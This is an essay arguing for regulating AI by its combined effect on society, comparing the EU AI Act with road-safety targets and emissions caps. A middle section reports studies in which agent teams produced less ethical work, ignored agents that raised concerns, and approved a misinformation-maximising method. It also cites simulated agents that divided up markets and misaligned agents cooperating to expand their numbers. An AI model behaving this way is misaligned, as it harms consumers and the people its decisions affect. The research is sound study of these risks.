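# Regulating AI by its total effect on society instead of system by system

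## Approving each system and limiting the total effect

A government can regulate a dangerous technology by checking each product before it goes on sale, or by limiting the total harm that all the products may cause. Sweden does both with cars. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model there, an approval authority must certify that it meets the technical requirements. Separately, the Swedish government has set a maximum of 133 road deaths for the whole country in 2030.

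Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rely on per-system compliance, in which each AI system, model or company must meet its own requirements. An aggregate target would instead set a limit or goal for the combined effect of every system in use. Supporters of this approach usually borrow from emissions caps and from bank rules that protect the financial system as a whole.

Type approval for cars shows how approving each product differs from limiting the total effect. *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval body, describes the EU's Regulation 2018/858 as a framework for approving vehicles and their components against a set of separate technical rules. The authority examines the type and the manufacturer's arrangements for making later cars match it. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds. An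 ordinary approval doesn't limit how many cars of that type go on the road or how fast people drive them.

The national limit starts with the total number of deaths. Sweden averaged 266 road deaths a year between 2017 and 2019, according to *Analysis of road safety trends 2022* by Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, and the government decided to halve that by 2030. Analysts then work out what this requires, using a method described in the European Commission's *Monitoring Road Safety Progress in the EU* (2026). They take the fatal crashes that happen today, estimate how likely each would be in 2030 given the cars and roads they expect by then, and work out what else would have to change. This gives them targets for conditions on the road. The share of traffic on national roads that keeps to the speed limit should rise to 80 percent, from 49 percent in 2020, and helmet use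 among cyclists should rise from 47 to 80 percent. But the share of new cars with five stars, the top rating from the crash-testing programme Euro NCAP, only has to rise from 89 to 90 percent. The Commission's document concludes that vehicle technology alone cannot deliver the reduction by 2030, and it calls for better roads, stricter speed enforcement and more protection for cyclists and pedestrians.

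Sweden will probably miss its target anyway. The country's transport statistics agency, Trafa, counted 203 road deaths in 2025 in *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, and its *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026) judged the recent pace too slow to make success likely. Deaths had already dropped to 221 by 2019, so they fell by only 18 over the next six years. Yet in 2024 Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the EU, 20 per million inhabitants against an average of 45. A country can have good cars and the lowest road death rate in the EU and still miss its own target, and approving each type of car would not reveal that.

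### How the EU AI Act approves a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI much as the EU regulates cars. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* traces the central procedure of the 2021 draft to European product-safety law, and the final version kept that design. Under the Act, a company that develops software to rank job applicants, for example, is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

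The company must first work out which level of risk its software falls under. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places few or no requirements on most AI systems. Between these, a system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a product covered by existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is by having a use on a list of sensitive uses, which includes scoring exams, scoring credit and sorting CVs. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. Ranking applicants is profiling, so the company's software is high-risk.

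The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, train and test it on data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, and give deployers usable instructions. The system must keep logs automatically, allow a person to oversee it, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written internal procedures for meeting these requirements reliably.

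The next step is the conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The provider of the ranking software carries out this assessment itself. A provider of biometric identification software needs a notified body, an independent organisation that the authorities have designated, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. For a surgical robot, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that medical devices already go through.

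Harmonised standards are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

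Once the system passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also found on toys and kettles, and registers software like the ranking tool in an EU database. A substantial change requires a new assessment. After the sale, the provider must collect performance data under a written monitoring plan and report serious incidents to the authorities, who can order a correction or take the system off the market.

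Little of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules will apply to the listed uses, including the ranking software, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments delayed the rules but changed little of their substance, which seems fair for the approval procedure. The delay matters less here than a transitional rule that exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Act therefore controls systems entering the market much more tightly than those already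 in use. A private employer that buys ranking software in November 2027 could use it for years without the provider ever completing the approval procedure.

The full procedure would give an authority good information about one ranking tool, but nobody following it would add up how all the ranking tools in a country affect the people looking for work there. The Act does take some account of scale. The Commission must consider how widely people use such systems before it adds a new use to the high-risk list, and a provider's monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". But these considerations inform a judgment about one product, or one type of product. The Act sets no limit on the total effect, so nobody can be found to have exceeded one.

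Kaminski points out that describing a harm as a risk usually means thinking about populations and systems more than about individual people. A provider does this when it estimates how often its software wrongly rejects someone, but the population it considers is only the people who encounter its own software.

### The six parts of an aggregate target

An aggregate target is a stated level of some effect, summed over all the systems in a named population and period, with someone answerable for meeting it. Checking for six parts helps to show whether a rule is an aggregate target. The table lists these parts for Sweden's target on road deaths and for an invented target on hiring software.

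| Part | Sweden's road-death target | An invented target for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity | People killed in road traffic in a year, excluding suicides | Qualified applicants whom ranking software rejected everywhere they applied that year |
| The population | All road traffic in Sweden | All applicants in one country and all the ranking tools that employers there use |
| The level | At most 133 | At most 10,000 |
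| The deadline | 2030 | 2030 |
| Who is answerable | The government sets the target and the Swedish Transport Administration leads the work | The labour ministry |
| What follows a miss | So far, slow progress has led to a new action plan | Stricter rules for every provider of ranking tools |

Each part involves a choice that someone could contest. Sweden leaves suicides out of its road-death count and tracks them separately; there were 44 in 2023, equal to about a third of the limit of 133. The level is also a total, which Sweden pursues regardless of outside factors such as the amount of traffic, so if people drive more, each kilometre has to become safer. A standard for each car, or a rate per kilometre, would let deaths rise with traffic. For software that can spread to millions of users within weeks, the difference between a rate and a total could be very large.

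Such targets tend to be weakest at making anyone answerable for meeting them. The EU as a whole also aims to halve road deaths by 2030. It counted 19,940 in 2024, a fall of 12 percent in five years, which the European Commission says is well short of the 4.6 percent a year it needs. The target specifies a quantity, population, level and deadline, but member states do not have to adopt it and may set their own, according to *What does EU road safety policy look like?* by the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV. Responsibility is clearer in Sweden, though the work is still spread widely. The national action plan of May 2026 brings together around 40 organisations and more than 300 measures, according to SAFER (2026), a Swedish traffic-safety research centre that contributed to it. No carmaker has a quota of deaths to stay within, so these targets are not caps, which fix a maximum total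 and also divide it among the sources.

### Limits that apply to one model or one company

Several rules in AI policy contain a number or the word "systemic", so people could easily mistake them for aggregate targets. The best known is the AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. Once training a model has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must then notify the Commission and, unless it can show that the model is an exception, assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", report serious incidents, secure the model against intruders, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments did not delay these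 duties.

The threshold applies to the number of operations used to train each model separately. If twenty companies each trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, they would use 1.8 × 10^26 in total and none would trigger the presumption, although the Commission can designate a model on other grounds. A company may also exceed the threshold by any amount if it takes on the duties, and this doesn't change its competitors' obligations.

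The duties come closer to an aggregate target than the threshold does, because a provider has to consider effects on the whole Union. But each provider assesses its own model, and no limit applies to the providers' combined total. The term "systemic risk" makes this easy to miss because it has an older, different meaning in finance.

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that the whole financial system stops working. When a bank fails, its lenders take losses. Other banks sell the same kinds of assets to raise cash, prices fall, and banks that had looked sound get into trouble too. The danger comes from the links between banks and the similarity of their assets, so supervisors require capital buffers meant to protect the whole system. In the AI Act, systemic risk means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU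 market, because of the model's reach or its possible effects on health, safety, rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

A risk can be systemic in one sense and not the other. A model that could help one person make a dangerous pathogen may pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense even if it has no connection to any other AI system. Thousands of small trading programs that all react to the same signal could pose one in the financial sense, even if each used far fewer than 10^25 operations in training. Most arguments for aggregate targets are about systemic risk in the financial sense, so the Act's use of the word gives them less support than it might seem to.

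Companies' own capability thresholds also limit models one at a time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, ties the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking. The company tests its own model and applies its own safeguards. If four other companies release equally capable models that month, the danger to the public may well change even though this model is no more or less capable than before.

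The hardest case is a proposed ceiling on the autonomy of AI agents, because Boddy and Joseph (2025) compare it to environmental limits. AI agents are systems that act through tools or other software with limited human direction. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes measuring an agent's "agency" separately from its intelligence, along three dimensions: how rigidly it holds to its preferences, how far it operates without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Boddy and Joseph would train probes, which are simple statistical detectors, to estimate each dimension from the numbers inside the model as it runs. A controller would then adjust those numbers. If *h* is the model's internal state at some layer and *v* is the direction associated with, say, persistence, the controller replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* and varies α until the probe's reading reaches a chosen setting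 between −1 and 1. Regulators could set different limits for different industries, plus a hard maximum to prevent harm on the scale of a society. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing.

Boddy and Joseph aptly compare the hard maximum to emission standards, which limit what each car emits per kilometre. Every car can meet the standard while total emissions from traffic rise. Similarly, a million agents could each be just under the maximum and all comply, which counts against reading it as an aggregate target. An aggregate version might limit the total hours that agents above a certain level of independence could run in a country each year. It would need an authority responsible for that total, and would be a much bigger undertaking than fitting a dial to each agent.

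### Regulating above the level of the product

Quite a few people who write about AI law are dissatisfied with product-by-product rules, but not all of them propose numerical targets. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin want the law to regulate AI as a technology, from the research stage onwards, as well as its particular uses. Some of their reasons concern total effects. They worry that biased systems will compound one another's effects as they spread through hiring, lending and health care, and that cheap AI fraud will wear down trust among people who never fall for it. They also argue that many risks are inherent in the technology, that passing a separate law for each harm would be slow and leave gaps, and that developers cannot control how others use a general-purpose system after its release.

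Arbel and colleagues' main remedy, however, is approval in advance. A firm would need permission before it developed a new AI system or applied one in a new context, and would have to justify the system on grounds such as safety, accuracy and non-discrimination. This is stricter than the AI Act and starts earlier, but the regulator would still decide on one application at a time. Arbel and colleagues use "systemic" to mean regulation at the level of the technology, and they propose no maximum for the combined harm. One could add such a maximum, which would give the licensing authority a reason to refuse the hundredth individually acceptable system after approving ninety-nine.

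In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht discusses the disputed claim that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. If the claim is true, Leicht argues, the damage came from many devices and services spreading together, so no single decision to release a phone or an app caused it, and stricter checks on each product would not have prevented it. AI companions, advisers and therapists could cause harm in the same way.

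Leicht's essay recommends regulating the inputs to AI rather than limiting outcomes. Policy would focus on the companies that build the models and on the control of data and computing power. Leicht accepts that this would allow "some preventable near-future harms", partly because product rules count harms without weighing them against benefits, when the same model can tutor a child and help a criminal. This objection has less force against some aggregate targets. A limit on total road deaths, for example, favors a driving system that causes a few crashes and prevents many more. But it doesn't count the benefit of shorter journeys, and a regulator has no obvious unit for weighing the tutoring against the crime. Leicht also objects that people cannot list in advance all the ways a technology may change the world. An aggregate target needs a shorter list, but whoever sets it must still decide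 beforehand which effects to count.

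## Why systems that each pass can still cause harm together

The argument for aggregate targets is that AI law mostly limits the harm each system may cause, but some harms depend on how many systems people use, how similar the systems are, or how they affect one another. Every system can therefore pass its own check while nothing limits the total harm.

The claim about the law fits the EU AI Act, but some other laws already cover more than the single model. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) point out that under American fair-lending law, the whole pattern of a bank's loans can count as discriminatory, whichever models produced it. All three work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. Even this law applies to one bank at a time, so a person refused by every bank in the country appears in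 each bank's figures as a single refusal.

Harm can build up because there are many systems (accumulation), because many systems make the same errors (shared faults), or because systems affect one another (interaction). Each of these claims needs different evidence. Even if every system passes its checks, total harm isn't guaranteed to be low, though it may be.

### Accumulation

Suppose that 10 million AI agents each take 1,000 actions a day and that one action in 10 million is harmful. Together they take 10 billion actions a day, 1,000 of them harmful. If companies deploy ten times as many agents, there will be 10,000 harmful actions a day, although each agent is as safe as before and would pass the same test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives this kind of repeated exposure as one reason why near-perfect behaviour in each system may not be enough.

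Testing also gets harder as the number of actions grows. To be 95 percent confident that an agent does harm less than once in 10 million actions, a tester has to watch about 30 million actions and see no harmful ones. Keeping the total at 1,000 harmful actions after the tenfold expansion would require a rate of one in 100 million, and confirming that rate would require a test ten times as long. These figures optimistically assume that the test resembles real use.

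A limit on harm per agent doesn't cap the total, but a growing number of harmful actions doesn't necessarily leave society worse off. Whether the total is too high depends partly on what the agents replaced. If people used to perform the same 10 billion tasks a day and did harm once in a million, they caused 10,000 harmful actions a day, and the original 10 million agents would cut that to 1,000.

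Some totals matter much more once they pass a certain size. People could always send a public authority hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings, but the time and money this took kept the numbers down. Großmann notes that AI can reduce the time and money needed so much that submissions overwhelm an office that expects them to come from people. An inspector who checked each filing, or each program that writes filings, might find nothing wrong with any of them.

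European law often relies on injured people to complain, which works badly when the harms are small and numerous. If each of the 10,000 harmful actions wrongly cost someone five euros, the losses would total 50,000 euros a day, and perhaps nobody would sue. Each person's harm seems too small to justify the cost of challenging it, which Smuha (2021) calls the threshold problem in *Beyond the individual*. People may also not know that a system harmed them, or may have agreed to its use in return for a service they wanted.

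Smuha separates individual, collective and societal harm, and illustrates them with a facial recognition system that works worse on people of colour. Individual harm occurs when the system leads to discrimination against one person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group. Societal harm affects everyone, including people the system never scans, because everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. According to Smuha, societal harm usually comes from widespread or repeated use, appears late, and has so many contributors that few feel responsible.

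An aggregate target suits collective harm best, because collective harm is a sum of harms to individuals. The hypothetical target for hiring software, at most 10,000 qualified applicants rejected everywhere, measures this kind of harm. It would not capture a general loss of faith in fair hiring, which even people with secure jobs might feel. A government concerned about that loss would need a separate measure, and its choice of measure would be much easier to dispute than a count of applicants.

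### Shared faults

Even when the number of errors stays the same, who bears them matters a great deal. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies considering the same ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, all ten candidates get at least two offers. Every company has a 20 percent error rate in both cases, so an inspector examining one company at a time couldn't tell the cases apart.

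Toups and colleagues then looked for this overlap in commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They used records from 2020 to 2022 of three systems tested on each of eleven datasets. The tasks were recognising emotions in faces, spoken commands, and positive or negative opinions in text. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems failed on 22, 26 and 47 percent of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9 percent. On all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than independent errors would explain.

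Improving individual systems did little to reduce the errors they all shared. When one system improved, only about 10 percent of its gains came on cases that both of its competitors also got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected. For example, Amazon's system for judging opinions in text became more accurate on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 errors that the other two systems also made, but it made 78 new errors that they also made.

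People make shared errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models for spotting skin cancer with two dermatologists, and the doctors' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The doctors' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin colour.

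Those systems are now old, but language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

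Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar when he asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now several generations old, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. He found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the website the questions came from. This is weak reassurance, because those forecasters were unusually skilled and the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

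The main objection to all these figures is that some questions are harder than others, so even two unrelated models would both succeed on easy questions and both fail on hard ones. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two collections of multiple-choice answers that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. The same objection applies to Spiro's correlation, since an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

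Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent, however, and their data can't show whether they are. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared to have little in common, but the similarity became visible once they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of how independent models would behave can explain away any pattern of agreement.

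Toups and colleagues argue that the reason makes little difference to a person whom every system fails. But it matters a lot for the remedy. If some CVs are hard for any software to judge, an employer who switches to another supplier will reject the same people. If the models share a weakness because they learned from the same data, more varied models could help. So the objection weakens the case for simply requiring employers to use different models, but it has little effect on the case for a target that counts people rejected everywhere.

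Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. They had 20 language models rate 60 CVs and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent would get none. If all the firms used a single model for the same job, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview, leaving 75 percent with none. Some of the CVs were a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections are unfair.

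In a further simulation, each of 30 firms had one vacancy and could go down its list of applicants until somebody accepted. When all the firms used one model, the applicants who found work got jobs, on average, at firms they liked better, because those with offers tended to have several to choose from. The firms did worse, since they were more likely to miss the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. A labour ministry would therefore see a problem if it counted people without interviews, but might see an improvement if it asked new employees how much they liked their jobs.

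Individual firms can't be relied on to avoid this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone collectively worse off than separate, less accurate evaluators would. A firm that buys the most accurate tool on the market is doing nothing wrong, and it can't see whom the other firms reject.

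Shared faults also weaken the case for using AI systems to check one another. In an experiment described in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The extra nine agents brought no measurable benefit, as their market was right 67.6 percent of the time, give or take 5.2 points, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent working alone.

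### Interaction

Systems can also cause harm through what they do to one another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this by giving the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers wrote ten assignments for an imaginary consultancy, based on conduct that had led US federal agencies to take action against companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The study also included two programming tasks, one on recommending news and one on deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

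With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters scored 74 consultancy proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which came from teams. The teams averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more assignments, which explains part of the gap, but about 78 percent of it remained in a separate comparison that excluded refusals.

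The records of the agents' work suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent split the job into pieces, and an agent that only had to prepare a financial projection didn't consider who might get hurt. Second, agents with a broader role did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Having another agent review the work didn't help much. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced one.

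The effect varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consultancy assignments and nearly vanished on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. Interaction between agents can therefore make behaviour worse, though a better model can remove much of the problem. Tests on single agents don't show in advance which tasks will still go wrong.

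This experiment supports aggregate targets less than it may seem, because one company could build, sell and test such a team as a single product, and a conformity assessment could then cover the whole team. The harder cases involve agents from different companies that meet in a market or on a platform, where no provider controls the others' agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which competing agents divided up a simulated market without being told to. In other experiments, groups of agents that showed no bias individually settled on biased conventions. Großmann reviews a partly overlapping set of studies and cautions that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

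There is even less evidence from real deployments. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents in an automated electricity grid might all rush to buy or sell at once, or keep prices high without any agreement. These scenarios were constructed to identify risks, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

Tests on a few agents could be misleading if the way agents interact depends on the size of the group. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) develops a simple mathematical theory of misaligned agents that cooperate to expand their numbers. In this theory, cooperation creates a critical population size, below which a group shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. A safe result with 100 agents might therefore not hold for 100,000. Crawley and Tanaka propose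 "population pacing", in which developers deploy gradually larger groups in controlled environments to estimate the critical size. They call their model a toy theory, and nobody knows the critical size for real agents or whether there is one.

### A proof from lending

Non-compositionality means that every part can pass its own check while the whole breaks a collective requirement. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this is possible. One example is enough for the proof because they claim only that such systems exist.

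In their example, two groups of loan applicants have the same average creditworthiness, and creditworthiness varies equally within each group. One group has long credit histories, while the other has "thin files", meaning the lender has little data about them. The lender's software estimates each applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger for thin files. It approves everyone whose final score reaches a threshold. The local check requires that two applicants with the same score in the same context receive the same decision.

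For example, suppose creditworthiness in both groups follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the penalties are 0.2 and 0.6, the threshold is 0, and the estimates have no random errors.

| | Long credit history | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Average creditworthiness | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Creditworthiness needed for approval | 0.2 | 0.6 |
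| Share approved | 42% | 27% |

Suppose two applicants each have a creditworthiness of 0.4. The one with a long credit history gets a score of 0.2 and a loan, while the one with a thin credit history gets a score of −0.2 and is refused. The local check never compares them because their scores differ, and every decision passes. If the collective requirement is that approval rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points, the lenders exceed that limit by almost 10 points.

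The proof is valid, but it shows less about large numbers of systems than it seems to. The same gap would appear with a single lender, and a regulator could find it by comparing approval rates at that lender. The failure comes from a check that measures the wrong thing. The hiring example makes a stronger case for assessing systems together, because the harm there lies in the overlap between the three companies' decisions, which no statistic about one company can reveal.

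De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the gap widens over time. It has 200 credit-scoring components and two equally creditworthy groups, and the estimates for thin files are about twice as noisy. All the components receive the same signal about losses on the bank's loans and respond by penalising uncertainty more and more. Averaged across 20 runs, the difference in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 steps, although no component failed its local check. In a second version, a controller held the difference at 5.2 points by restricting a tenth of the components whenever it exceeded 5 points and correcting the rest of the excess.

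The paper doesn't claim to show that all consistent lending software becomes discriminatory in combination, and it doesn't estimate the effect at real banks. The components are simple formulas, not language models, and they never coordinate. The 5-point limit is a setting in the simulation and has no legal meaning. The controller had immediate access to the true gap, and the paper doesn't estimate what its interventions would cost a bank. The number of components also seems to matter little, since a single lender that grew more cautious at the same pace would produce much the same gap.

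### Stricter rules for each system

Regulators could keep checking systems one by one but check them better, or tighten the limits as companies deploy more systems. These approaches work best against harm that accumulates across many systems. A regulator who wants no more than 1,000 harmful actions a day could divide 1,000 by the number of actions all agents take a day and cap each agent's rate of harmful actions at the result. If the number of agents grows tenfold, the permitted rate falls to a tenth and the total stays the same.

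But somebody then has to choose the figure of 1,000 and keep track of everyone's agents. That amounts to an aggregate target, which the regulator enforces through rules for each system. Providers can't do this on their own. Suppose ten providers may each cause at most 100 harmful actions a day, however many agents they run. Their total can't exceed 1,000, but if ten more companies enter the market under the same rule, the total allowed rises to 2,000 without anyone deciding to raise it.

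Better local rules can also limit shared faults. The share of people whom every system fails can't be larger than the error rate of the most accurate system. If one speech recogniser fails on only 1 percent of recordings, for example, then all recognisers can fail together on at most 1 percent. For tasks with a clear right answer, strict accuracy rules might reduce this kind of exclusion enough. They help less in hiring, where people disagree about who is qualified and the software may make many errors. Accuracy rules also don't control when errors occur, so systems that depend on one supplier can each have an excellent average record and still all break down on the same day.

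Lowering the permitted error rate as deployment grows wouldn't address the overlap between systems' errors. Two hiring tools with the same error rate can wrongly reject the same people or different people, and a lower limit applies equally to both cases. A regulator could instead require a new tool to make different errors from those of tools already on the market. Someone would then have to compare the tools' decisions about the same applicants, which an assessment of one product doesn't do.

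When harm comes from interaction between agents, the way to regulate it depends largely on who controls them. If one company runs the whole group, requiring it to test the agents together may well be enough, and Shen and colleagues recommend such tests. If the agents belong to different companies, each provider would have to test its own agent against competitors' agents, which it may not have access to and which can change after the test. Stricter limits on each agent could still reduce the damage if harm rises gradually with the number of agents. But if there is a critical size of the kind Crawley and Tanaka describe, a regulator would have to limit the number of agents across all companies, and would first need a reasonable estimate of that size.

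## Caps on a shared quantity

Governments have long dealt with companies that each pollute a little but together pollute too much, sometimes by capping their combined pollution. Under many caps, companies can trade their shares of the total, so those that can cut pollution cheaply do most of the cutting.

### How cap-and-trade works

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) began in 2005. According to the European Commission (2025), it covers energy, industry, shipping and some aviation, which produce about 40 percent of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. The European Environment Agency describes the cap as a fixed quantity of emission allowances that shrinks over time. Each allowance lets its holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect.

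Each year the authorities auction some allowances and give others away, mostly to industries that might otherwise move abroad. Every company measures its emissions and pays an accredited verifier to check the figures. A company with spare allowances can sell them or keep them for later years. By 30 September each company must surrender one allowance for every tonne it emitted in the previous year. If it has too few, it pays a fine of 100 euros per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still has to hand over the missing allowances.

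To see why companies trade allowances, suppose factories A and B each emit 100 tonnes a year, and the government caps their total at 120 tonnes and gives each factory 60 allowances. At A, the cost of avoiding one more tonne starts at zero and rises by 1 euro with every tonne avoided, so avoiding *q* tonnes costs ½*q*² euros. At B, the cost rises three times as fast, so avoiding *q* tonnes costs 1.5*q*² euros.

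| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes A avoids | 40 | 60 |
| Tonnes B avoids | 40 | 20 |
| What A spends on cuts | €800 | €1,800 |
| What B spends on cuts | €2,400 | €600 |
| What B pays A for allowances | – | €1,200 |
| Final cost to A | €800 | €600 |
| Final cost to B | €2,400 | €1,800 |
| Total cost | €3,200 | €2,400 |

If both factories cut 40 tonnes, the last tonne costs A 40 euros and B 120 euros, so B would pay A to cut more. They keep trading until cutting one more tonne would cost each of them 60 euros, which becomes the price of an allowance. B buys 20 allowances at that price, both factories save money, and the total is still 120 tonnes. If a third factory opens, it has to buy allowances from A or B, which raises the price but leaves the total unchanged.

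The penalty has to be strict enough to keep the total within the cap. If the only consequence of a missing allowance were a fine of 50 euros, A would stop after cutting 50 tonnes and B after about 17, because further cuts would cost more than the fine. Together they would emit about 133 tonnes. The EU avoids this by requiring emitters to hand over the missing allowances as well as pay the fine.

### Rate standards and ambient standards

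A rate standard limits pollution per unit of output. If factories A and B each make 100 machines a year, a limit of 0.6 tonnes per machine also keeps their total to 120 tonnes. But if both double their output, they can legally emit 240 tonnes. Letting companies trade doesn't change this. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes credit programmes, in which a company earns credits by emitting less than a baseline and sells them to companies that emit more. Every new company that emits less than the baseline earns new credits, so total emissions can keep rising as the economy grows.

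An ambient standard limits how much pollution the air or water may contain. Suppose a river carries 100 million litres a day and its water may contain at most 0.1 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. The river can then take 10 kilograms a day. The regulator might hold back 1 kilogram as a margin for error, expect 5 from farms, and divide the remaining 4 among the sewage works through their permits. If a drought halves the flow, the standard allows only 5 kilograms a day.

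Sweden's limit on road deaths and the hypothetical target for hiring software resemble ambient standards because they set the outcome first. A cap is easier to enforce because each source can measure its own emissions, while the maker of one hiring tool can't see whom the other tools reject.

### The American and European records

The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act created the first large cap-and-trade scheme, to reduce the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. It applied to the 110 dirtiest power stations from 1995 and to almost all fossil-fuel power stations from 2000. The law eventually limited their total emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. Owners received most allowances free, based largely on how much fuel each plant had burned in the 1980s. Monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. Owners who exceeded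 their allowances paid 2,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, for each excess ton and lost an equal number of allowances the following year.

*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that sulfur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, while their coal-fired generation rose by 25 percent. A limit on each plant's emission rate would have allowed more pollution as generation grew. Estimates suggest that trading cost 15 to 90 percent less than telling each plant what to do.

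Some plants would have switched to low-sulphur coal even without the cap, because the deregulation of American railways had made it cheaper to bring that coal from Wyoming to power stations in the Midwest. A national cap also doesn't control where the pollution lands. Later rules to protect states downwind of the power stations required deeper cuts and restricted trading between states, after which the original allowances became almost worthless.

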